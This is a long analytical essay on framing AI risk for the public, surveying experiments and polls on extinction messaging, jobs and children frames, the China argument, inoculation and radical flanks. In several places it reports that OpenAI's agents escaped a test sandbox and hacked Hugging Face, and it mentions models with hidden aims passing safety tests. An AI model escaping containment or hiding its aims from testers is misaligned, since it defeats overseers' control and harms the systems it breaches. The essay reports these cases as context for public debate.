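### How catastrophe headlines affect other worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of existential risk makes the public worry less about AI's immediate harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

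Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about catastrophe, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

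| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
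| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would look significant by chance even if all were false, so the researchers adjusted the p-values.

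Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction claim, and it just misses the threshold. The larger June experiment found a small rise. The unadjusted p-value from June implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely, though a very small one remains possible. The results may differ partly because people rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind in May and all of them in June.

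The catastrophe headlines made catastrophe more believable, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but people still thought immediate harms were more likely. They also rated the potential impact of existential and immediate risks about the same. That is hard to understand if they were thinking of human extinction, so some may not have taken the scenarios literally.

These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, but they provide little evidence about the effect of reading such headlines for months. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones. The results in the table also don't show whether talk of present harms makes people less worried about catastrophe,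 which matters to any safety advocate considering talking about present harms instead.

### Media space, money and lawmakers' time

The experiments can't test the other three parts of the claim, since the researchers chose the headlines and no participant controlled a budget. But Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of drastic measures against AI, thinks the broader claim is also wrong. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said he had been mistaken about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the rival coalitions had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were unwilling to cooperate.

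Anthis and colleagues note that there are relatively few large studies of how people discuss AI. To test whether extinction stories reduce coverage of bias, surveillance and labour, a useful study would count articles on those topics before and after a surge of extinction stories, and compare the change with the earlier trend. A fall in those topics' share of AI coverage wouldn't be enough to show distraction, because extinction stories might displace news about subjects other than AI and leave the number of articles on bias unchanged.

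The evidence is mixed on whether talk of extinction draws money away from work on AI's present harms. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed to AI safety research. But funders of work on present harms did not withdraw when extinction became a popular subject in 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in a 2021 grant. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. These funders might have given even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

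The distraction claim is most plausible when it is about lawmakers' time. Müller and Spielkamp point out that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access to a lawmaker, but not that he neglected anything as a result. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. An international summit may be a special case, because governments can deal with many present harms through their own laws.

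### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work at the Seismic Foundation and two other organizations, want governments to prevent catastrophe. But in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they advise campaigners not to lead with it, basing this advice on three ideas from psychology.

- People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defensive, so they cling to their existing worldview and dismiss the message.
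- People underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying. A forecast like "AI 2027", which depends on AI speeding up its own development, therefore feels unrealistic.
- People engage more with information they can relate to themselves. Most people can imagine losing a job or a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring how these ideas apply to AI, without direct experimental evidence. One of their examples also counts against the idea about death. They cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in raising public concern, and explain that its audience knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This accounts for why viewers could relate to the film, but not for why they didn't turn away from a story about mass death.

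Their main data come from a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 maxdiff questions, people picked the best and worst of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

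The survey asked people which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but it didn't measure whether they acted. The scores are also relative. If a jobs message led three people in a thousand to sign a petition and an extinction message led two, the jobs message would score higher, though neither would have mobilized many people.

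The same researchers' focus groups suggest that children may be a better subject for a campaign than jobs, even though jobs came first in the survey. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a reason for political action, because many thought retraining was their own responsibility. They repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides had become news stories about the dangers of chatbots.

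Google searches are the closest the paper comes to evidence of behaviour. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the British summit, then rose in late August 2025 with news of Raine's death. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that searches are volatile and don't predict sustained campaigning. Their claim that years of extinction warnings had failed to mobilize the public also needs updating after the response to Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026.

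### A talk on extinction at Harvard

A longer argument may work where a one-line message fails. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

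About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. A third of the 89 raised their estimates, 7 per cent lowered them and the rest kept them the same. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

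Newcomers changed their minds most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This group is too small to show that experts found the argument weak, but the result suggests that the same talk would have less effect on an audience that already knew the subject.

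The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, so the results are weak evidence about people who would avoid one. They are also a poor test of terror management theory, because people who hate thinking about death probably stayed at home. The study had no control group, such as ticket holders who heard a talk on another subject. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The researchers were also the speaker and the moderator.

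Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average increase falls from 6.4 points to about 4.4. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they knew before.

### Experiments from 2026

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to comparing the main frames. The firm played scripts about AI to groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to register their reactions. In July the case for catastrophic risk rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging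 Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible.

Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face attack, then moving on to catastrophe and specific rules. This order seems sensible, but Engagious doesn't report testing any other, and it had no comparison group. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Any of these changes might have helped. Participants disbelieved many promises in a rival script about AI's benefits, but Engagious called that script's arguments weak, so a better one might have done well.

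Other researchers have tested whether making a distant risk personal changes what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies on science funding or satellite security. The stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but they affected attitudes to satellite security much more than attitudes to science funding. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), parents read a letter about climate change from a hypothetical future child or another future person. Neither letter worked detectably better than a factual report. Making a risk feel close therefore doesn't reliably win support for a policy, which weakens the argument that personal relevance is what a campaign needs most.

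Campaigns can also struggle to make job loss feel urgent. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which people read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group got no date. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The experiment mainly tested whether a deadline matters, so a message about dignity or wages might still work.

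The pollster Blue Rose Research found that economic messages about AI could affect voters. It combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and reported that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. But one of its examples is the advertisement with the job-loss figure that ITIF criticized, so a message can be relevant to people's lives and still rest on a claim without good evidence.

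| Test | Comparison | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagious, 2026 | Hugging Face attack instead of executives' warnings | Whether catastrophe seemed plausible | "Sizable", but with no control group |
| Blue Rose Research, 2025–26 | Populist AI videos and videos on other topics | Support for Democrats | Larger for AI videos |
| *The As-If Machine*, 2026 | Personal story and standard text | How close the risk felt | +0.36 and +0.38 standard deviations |
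| | Personal story and standard text | Policy attitudes | +0.16 on science funding, +0.54 on satellite security |
| *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, 2026 | Personal letter and factual report (1,654 parents) | Climate policy support and donations | No significant effect |
| UC Merced, 2024 | Arrival dates for job-threatening AI and no date | Beliefs about automation | "Stubborn" beliefs |

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. An increase of 0.36 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the group to above about 64 per cent of it.

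The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three randomized survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in total, each with a control group that read no message. But all the messages were about bias in AI, and the surveys ended in March 2023, so they can't show whether bias is a better subject than extinction.

To compare messages about extinction, loss of control, jobs and children directly, researchers would show each to a separate group, keep them equally long and vivid, and show a control group no message. They would then record who contacted a legislator and ask participants about AI again several weeks later. If 2 per cent of people contacted a legislator after one message and 3 per cent after another, researchers would need about 3,800 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

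### Matching the frame to the result

An extinction warning can attract a lot of attention if it comes from an insider and follows alarming events, as Coxon's did. The search data suggest that a child's death does more than such a warning to make people look up regulation.

When the goal is to change public opinion, the choice of risk depends on which belief a campaigner wants to change. Headlines about catastrophe made people more likely to believe in catastrophe, and a talk probably did the same for willing listeners. For raising the salience of AI, jobs and children look more promising, though the evidence is mainly what people say about their own concerns. In the poll that Jain described, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain expects opinion to move quickly once people feel the effects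 themselves.

Politicians are more likely to act on a risk when voters can recognize its victims. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 letter from state attorneys general to AI companies as an example of the concern about chatbots and children. The claim about politicians is a judgment from cases, since no experiment described here measured what politicians did.

The choice is hardest for anyone who wants a law, because talking about concrete harms can win support for a rule that does nothing to prevent catastrophe. Neither an age limit on chatbots nor a retraining scheme for displaced workers would have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping their sandbox. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over present harms will lead to broader measures such as testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, much as separate worries about air quality and wildlife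 grew into environmental policy. But they warn that a campaign could stall at symbolic bans, which could pacify the public without giving regulators any new capacity.

Even the broader measures reduce the risk of catastrophe only if legislators write them to do so. A required test might check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm but not whether the model can break into computers. Critics concerned with present harms face the reverse problem, since a law motivated by fear of extinction may cover only the largest models and exclude biased hiring software.

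Campaigners can reduce these risks by deciding which rule they want before they choose which risk to talk about. A story about a teenager and a chatbot gives people a good reason to want safety tests before a product's release, but much less reason to want limits on models that a company trains and uses only in-house. A campaign for those limits will have to talk about losing control of AI.

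## Choosing what to ask for and answering the case against it

A campaign that wants limits on the models companies use in-house has to say what the limits are. Opponents can then argue, for example, that those limits would delay new medicines or let China take the lead. Many voters hear both sides before they make up their minds, so a message that persuades only people who haven't heard the opposing argument is of limited use.

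### Testing a message with the reply attached

In "Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies" (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how frames work when people meet more than one. Participants gave their opinions on a plan to limit urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Chong and Druckman had asked other people beforehand which arguments they found strong. For the growth plan, the strong argument in favour was that it would preserve open space, and the strong one against was its economic cost.

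In these experiments, a strong frame changed opinion when people saw it alone, but strong frames from both sides largely cancelled out. Repeating a weak frame had little effect, and when people saw it alongside a strong opposing frame, it sometimes pushed them away from the side that used it. Repetition may win attention for a meme, but the quality of the argument affected opinion much more than repetition did.

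Chong and Druckman's "Dynamic Public Opinion" (2010) separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to whichever side they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier message had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message held on to their opinion better.

None of these experiments dealt with AI, but a campaign can copy the design. It would divide people at random into four groups, who see the message, the opponent's reply, both, or neither. As an invented example, suppose 50 per cent of the people who see neither support a rule. Message A raises support to 60 per cent alone, but only to 51 per cent when the reply follows. Message B raises it to 56 per cent alone and 55 per cent with the reply. A campaign that tested only its own messages would choose A. But if a share *q* of the audience hears the reply, support is 60 − 9*q*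 per cent with A and 56 − *q* per cent with B, so A is better only if fewer than half of the audience hear it. In a well-funded election campaign, nearly everyone does.

### Warning people before they meet an argument

Inoculation means warning people that someone will try to mislead them, showing them a weakened version of the misleading argument, and explaining what is wrong with it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines.

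*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. The first used a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether people are warming the planet. Participants who read only the petition lowered their estimate of the scientific consensus by about 5 percentage points. Those who read a warning before the petition raised theirs by about 7 points, probably because the warning also told them how strong the consensus is. Other participants read the petition days or weeks after the warning.

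| When people met the petition | Advantage of the warned group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| At once | 0.74 |
| After 8 days | 0.38 |
| After 29 days | 0.28 |
| After 29 days, with a second warning in between | 0.48 |

About half of the effect had disappeared after eight days. A second warning seemed to restore some of it, although the difference between one warning and two could be due to chance. The second warning clearly improved people's memory of the warning but didn't make them more motivated to resist. Maertens and colleagues also tested Bad News, an online game in which players spread fake stories. Its effect was slightly larger at first, at 0.78, but after nine days it had fallen to 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant.

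Most studies couldn't have detected this fading. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that 35 measured the effect only immediately after the inoculation.

Researchers also disagree about whether people learn to tell true from false or just become more suspicious. Suppose someone calls 70 per cent of false headlines and 30 per cent of true ones false before training, and 80 and 40 per cent after it. They now catch more false headlines, but are no better at telling true from false. *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023) reports roughly this pattern for Bad News and a similar game. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a study of Indian headlines, also found no improvement in telling true from false. But Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection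 theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and concluded that both games and videos consistently improved this ability. Their analysis uses much more data, though two of them also worked on the booster experiments and have an interest in the method.

Teaching people to recognize manipulation, known as inoculation, may not be enough to help them judge what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation helped participants identify emotional manipulation, but helped them judge what was true only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. The most relevant evidence for AI comes from climate policy, which is also contested. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested a warning on true and false statements for and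 against climate action. The warning improved judgments only of false statements in favour of delay, and by just 0.11 standard deviations.

A campaign can therefore expect a modest effect that halves in about a week, so it should warn people shortly before they hear the argument. These warnings suit a specific claim that people can check, such as the claim that SB 1047 would jail developers whose products someone else misused. They are a bad fit for the argument that regulation helps China, because informed people can honestly believe that forecast, and presenting it as a trick would mislead the audience.

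Opponents can use the same technique. If people hear often enough that every warning from an AI company's staff is marketing, they may dismiss one that is true.

### Standards, a ban or no rules

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June. The institute exists to turn public concern about AI into regulation, and it wrote the questions. Participants came from online panels that anyone can join, and the institute weighted their answers to match the electorate on age, education, past vote and other characteristics. Participants chose between two policies at a time.

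| Choice | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Local data centres with standards or with no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% |
| No new local data centres or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| No new local data centres or data centres with standards | 38% | 47% |

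Support for both bans depends heavily on the alternative offered. Support for a ban on more powerful AI was 63 per cent of voters against one alternative and only 21 per cent against another, so campaigners and their opponents could each truthfully report the figure that suits them. Support for a ban on local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent once people could choose standards instead, although the ban's wording was identical. The fall was almost the same in both parties, from 63 to 44 per cent among Democrats and from 49 to 29 per cent among Republicans. Many people who choose a ban seem to object to an unregulated AI industry, and will accept a milder measure offered as a way to control it.

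But it isn't clear what persuaded them in the data-centre question. The option with standards also offered job protections such as retraining, which may be why some people chose it. Neither option mentioned electricity bills or noise, so a company that promised safety tests for its models might find its neighbours just as hostile.

The 78 to 8 result also looks less impressive next to the question's full wording. The report says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which prints every question, shows that this one didn't mention any drawback of regulation. One option was standards to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons and from escaping human control. The other only made users responsible for illegal activity. Few people would choose the second option unless they already opposed regulation.

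Other questions in the survey did include an objection, and support for oversight was lower in all of them.

| Policy | Objection in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, official control over products | 65% | 19% |
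| Government testing for national security risks | Government influence, slower American development | 59% | 23% |

The policies differ, so the objections may not explain the whole difference. Still, 60 to 70 per cent is probably a better guide than 78 per cent to how standards would do in a debate. That is a large majority, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which doesn't share the institute's agenda, found something similar earlier in 2026. In its poll, 65 per cent of Americans thought government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 per cent about the right amount and 8 per cent too much.

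Forced choices can't show how strongly people hold a preference, whether they would have thought of either policy themselves, or what they would choose if given a third option. Standards and a ban each easily beat no regulation in separate questions, so only a question with all three options would show how the pro-regulation majority divides. Reading a one-sentence objection is also a weak substitute for seeing weeks of advertising.

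The survey's most lopsided results come from a different format, in which people agreed or disagreed with three statements. For example, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". This format encourages agreement. One of the statements also combines two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, so a person who accepts only one of them has no good answer.

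### The argument that rules help China

Advocates of light-touch regulation often argue that strict rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies carried on, and that the United States would be less safe if it fell behind. This argument is strong against a rule that stops American development altogether, but weaker against one that delays a release for a few weeks of testing, because such a short delay may not change who leads. A safety advocate can reply that a particular rule would cause little delay, that an agreement could bind China too, or that avoiding a catastrophe is worth losing the lead.

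The last of these replies does surprisingly well in polls. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research ran in early April. A majority preferred stricter rules even when told that the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more Republicans chose it than rejected it. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when it asked about American companies becoming less competitive. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China's AI development, so they care about the race even though most put safety first when a pollster makes them choose.

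Change Research asked people what government should do. A poll that asked what they feared produced a closer result. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, and 43 per cent chose limited regulation, while 33 per cent chose strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead. A campaign that treats the China argument as absurd will lose that third of voters.

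Poll sponsors with an interest in the answer can also make the argument look weaker than it is. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants copyright protected. More people supported guardrails than thought it important to lead China in technology. People can want both, so this comparison doesn't show which they would give up.

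An international agreement would answer the claim that China won't slow down, but public support for one varies widely with how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards in a question that included the objection that China would keep developing AI without restrictions. It found 55 per cent in favour, the lowest support for any form of oversight in the survey, and 26 per cent opposed. Fox News (2026) found voters split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

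Republicans answered very differently when the negotiator was Donald Trump. *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) found that 77 per cent of about 750 Republican voters supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, and 9 per cent opposed it. The poll is from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. The proposals differ too much to attribute the whole gap to Trump's name, but an advocate who wants Republican support for an agreement should probably mention who would sign it.

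| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, March | Registered voters | Bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict rules that might let China lead | 43% to 33% |
| Swartz, April | Registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead | Majority in favour |
| Fox News, May | Registered voters | Coordinate with other countries or act independently | 51% to 49% |
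| ARI, May | Republican voters | Trump negotiating an agreement with China | 77% to 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Likely voters | Shared standards, with the China objection included | 55% to 26% |

Some conservatives may like the agreement because it would bind China too. In July and August 2026, Engagious had small groups use dials to react to scripts. Some conservative men in these tests worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so they weren't against rules in general, and telling them that China doesn't matter would not have addressed their concern.

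Some rules respond to the rivalry with China, so a safety advocate can ask for them without disputing that China is a threat. Conservatives in the groups worried more than liberals about China getting hold of advanced chips. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported export controls on AI, and 71 per cent of Republicans and 65 per cent of Democrats supported requiring companies to protect their models against foreign governments. But talk of a dangerous rival also strengthens the case for racing, as Jan Kulveit described, and export controls may make Chinese leaders less willing to sign the agreement the advocate wants.

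### The optimistic message

Advocates of light-touch regulation appeal to fear of China, but they also promise cures, cheaper goods and easier lives. Engagious tested an optimistic script alongside the one for guardrails and found weak arguments in both.

| Script | Argument | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | AI makes people dumber | Users didn't think it was happening to them |
| Guardrails | "More regulation" | Conservatives preferred specific rules, because they distrusted bureaucracy |
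| Optimistic | AI will transform health, food production and the economy | Many participants didn't believe it |
| Optimistic | AI will solve its own energy problem | Participants didn't accept it |
| Optimistic | AI will be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children | Participants didn't see it that way |

Liberals accepted the specific rules too, though some thought companies would ignore them or that officials would enforce them badly.

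This isn't a fair comparison, because Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for guardrails. Engagious also doesn't name a client or say how many people took part.

Light-touch advocates appear to have published few message tests of their own. The Cicero Institute's poll is an exception, but its questions are loaded, so it doesn't measure how well the message would do against a competent reply. Campaigns usually keep their most useful research private, so the shortage of published tests isn't evidence that light-touch messages fail.

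Better evidence exists on the industry's grander promises. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) presents a November poll in which Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success.

- 65 per cent rejected a world without work, 20 per cent welcomed it and 15 per cent were unsure.
- 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions.
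- 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI.
- 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.
- 58 per cent said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing.

These answers are a problem for anyone who promotes AI by promising universal leisure. Teslo argues that people can see they would lose the bargaining power that comes from doing work other people need. She quotes Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, who predicted in an interview that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and said that people "should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". That quote is very useful to opponents of the industry.

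But people can reject a world without work and still want a new cancer drug, and the case for light-touch regulation usually rests on benefits of that kind. Napolitan News Service found in March that 39 per cent of voters thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 39 per cent thought they were bad. Eight months earlier the figures had been 48 and 28 per cent. Despite this sharp decline, campaigners with an optimistic message still start with about two in five voters on their side.

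Like the ban questions, the button question offers no milder alternative, and some of the 58 per cent would presumably choose standards if they could. The poll came after the September alarm, so it can't be compared directly with the June survey.

### Asking for a halt or for standards

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wants governments to stop frontier AI development worldwide. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a treaty that would stop companies from training the most powerful general systems until researchers know how to make them safe. Both say the halt must be international, which is also their answer to the argument about China.

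MIRI's case for asking for so much depends on its view of the danger. If nobody knows how to control a machine far more capable than people, a test can at best reveal the problem, and a model with hidden aims might pass. One uncontrolled system anywhere could cause a catastrophe, so good standards in one country wouldn't protect it. MIRI also thinks advocates should ask for what they believe is necessary. A senator who hears worried experts ask only for audits may reasonably conclude that audits would solve the problem. Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought that was too little to ask for.

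People who ask for standards reply that legislators could pass them soon. A law on testing and incident reports would also create the inspectors and records that a later halt would need, since a government can't enforce a limit on systems it knows nothing about. And people can support standards without agreeing about extinction. Engagious found that participants supported six measures, including government tests, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

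Companies may write standards that change nothing, and many Americans already suspect this. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 per cent of adults said that regulations drafted by the industry are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent said they mainly protect the public. An advocate who accepts industry-drafted rules as a first step may lose the supporters who made that step possible.

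Whether a halt or standards is the better demand depends on each campaign's chance of success and on how much risk the demand would remove. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign for a halt has a 2 per cent chance of success and a halt would remove 80 per cent of the risk. On average, the campaign removes 1.6 per cent of the risk. If a campaign for standards has a 40 per cent chance and standards would remove 5 per cent of the risk, it removes 2 per cent on average. With these odds of success, standards are the better demand only if they would remove more than 4 per cent of the risk. MIRI thinks they would remove almost none, so showing that standards are popular doesn't answer its argument. A poll is evidence about the chances of success, and the rest of the dispute is about whether testing and oversight can make very capable AI safe.

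The calculation also treats the two campaigns as separate, when each could change the other's chances.

### Whether radicals help moderates

The game between two camps left out the possibility that a camp's radicals, whom sociologists call its radical flank, make its moderates look reasonable. The radicals might also discredit everyone associated with the cause.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in "Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions" (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. One experiment was about animal rights and the other, which they registered in advance, was about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied whether the second group had radical aims and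 whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property.

Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more. Radical aims did not produce this effect.

That weakens a common defence of extreme demands. MIRI and PauseAI have a radical aim, but they pursue it with books, lobbying and lawful protest. On this evidence, their call for a worldwide halt wouldn't by itself make a law on safety tests look more attractive. The same applies to light-touch advocates who hope that a call for no regulation at all will make a permissive national rule look like a compromise.

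Climate protests in Britain provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no group shielded from the news, so other events that week may have contributed to the rise in support.

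Neither result is a reason for AI activists to turn to sabotage, let alone violence. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in "The Activist's Dilemma" (2020) that extreme protest reduces support for the movement that uses it. The 2022 experiments also gave participants clear descriptions of two distinct groups, whereas a newspaper reader may not be able to tell AI safety organizations apart. After the Molotov attack on Sam Altman's house, opponents had a strong incentive to present the attacker and a lobbyist for audits as parts of the same movement. Finally, the experiments measured support for a group, which is different from support for its policies or votes for a bill.

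A radical demand could still help in ways that these experiments didn't test. In a negotiation, legislators may offer standards to avoid a stricter law, but only if they think the stricter law could pass. Pollsters could look for a similar effect among voters by telling a random half of respondents that some people want a ban, then asking everyone to choose between standards and no regulation. If those told about the ban chose standards more often, the demand for a ban would be helping the moderates.

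The two demands are also more alike than their names suggest. The temporary ban in the AI Policy Institute survey would have prohibited more powerful systems until research showed that they were safe, and only 21 per cent preferred it to standards. Yet 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", which would also stop a company until there was proof. The questions differ in format and in the systems they cover, so the word "ban" may account for only part of the difference. A campaign could measure the word's effect by describing the same rule as a ban to half of its sample and as a condition for approval to the other half, and giving both halves the reply about China.

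The survey's mandatory standards contain a similar condition, because they would require companies to prevent AI from escaping human control. If MIRI is right that nobody can do this for a superhuman system, a regulator who enforced the standard strictly would have to stop companies from building one. But the standard would not stop them if they could meet it by filing a plan. An advocate who wants a standard to have the effect of a ban therefore has to specify what counts as proof and who decides whether a company has provided it.

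## Answering attacks on motives and funding

Opponents of a safety standard can avoid arguing about what it should require by saying that the people asking for it belong to a cult, serve a rival company or inspire violence. Safety advocates do much the same when they dismiss an argument for light regulation because an investor made it.

A speaker's motives matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word for a claim, though they can't show whether the claim is true. Evan Hubinger estimates that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. This is a personal judgment, so it is fair to ask what he gains by stating it. Motives matter much less for the claim that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI admitted that they did.

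### Five charges

Attacks on safety advocates allege fanaticism, self-interest, hidden funding, partisanship or incitement to violence, and often several at once.

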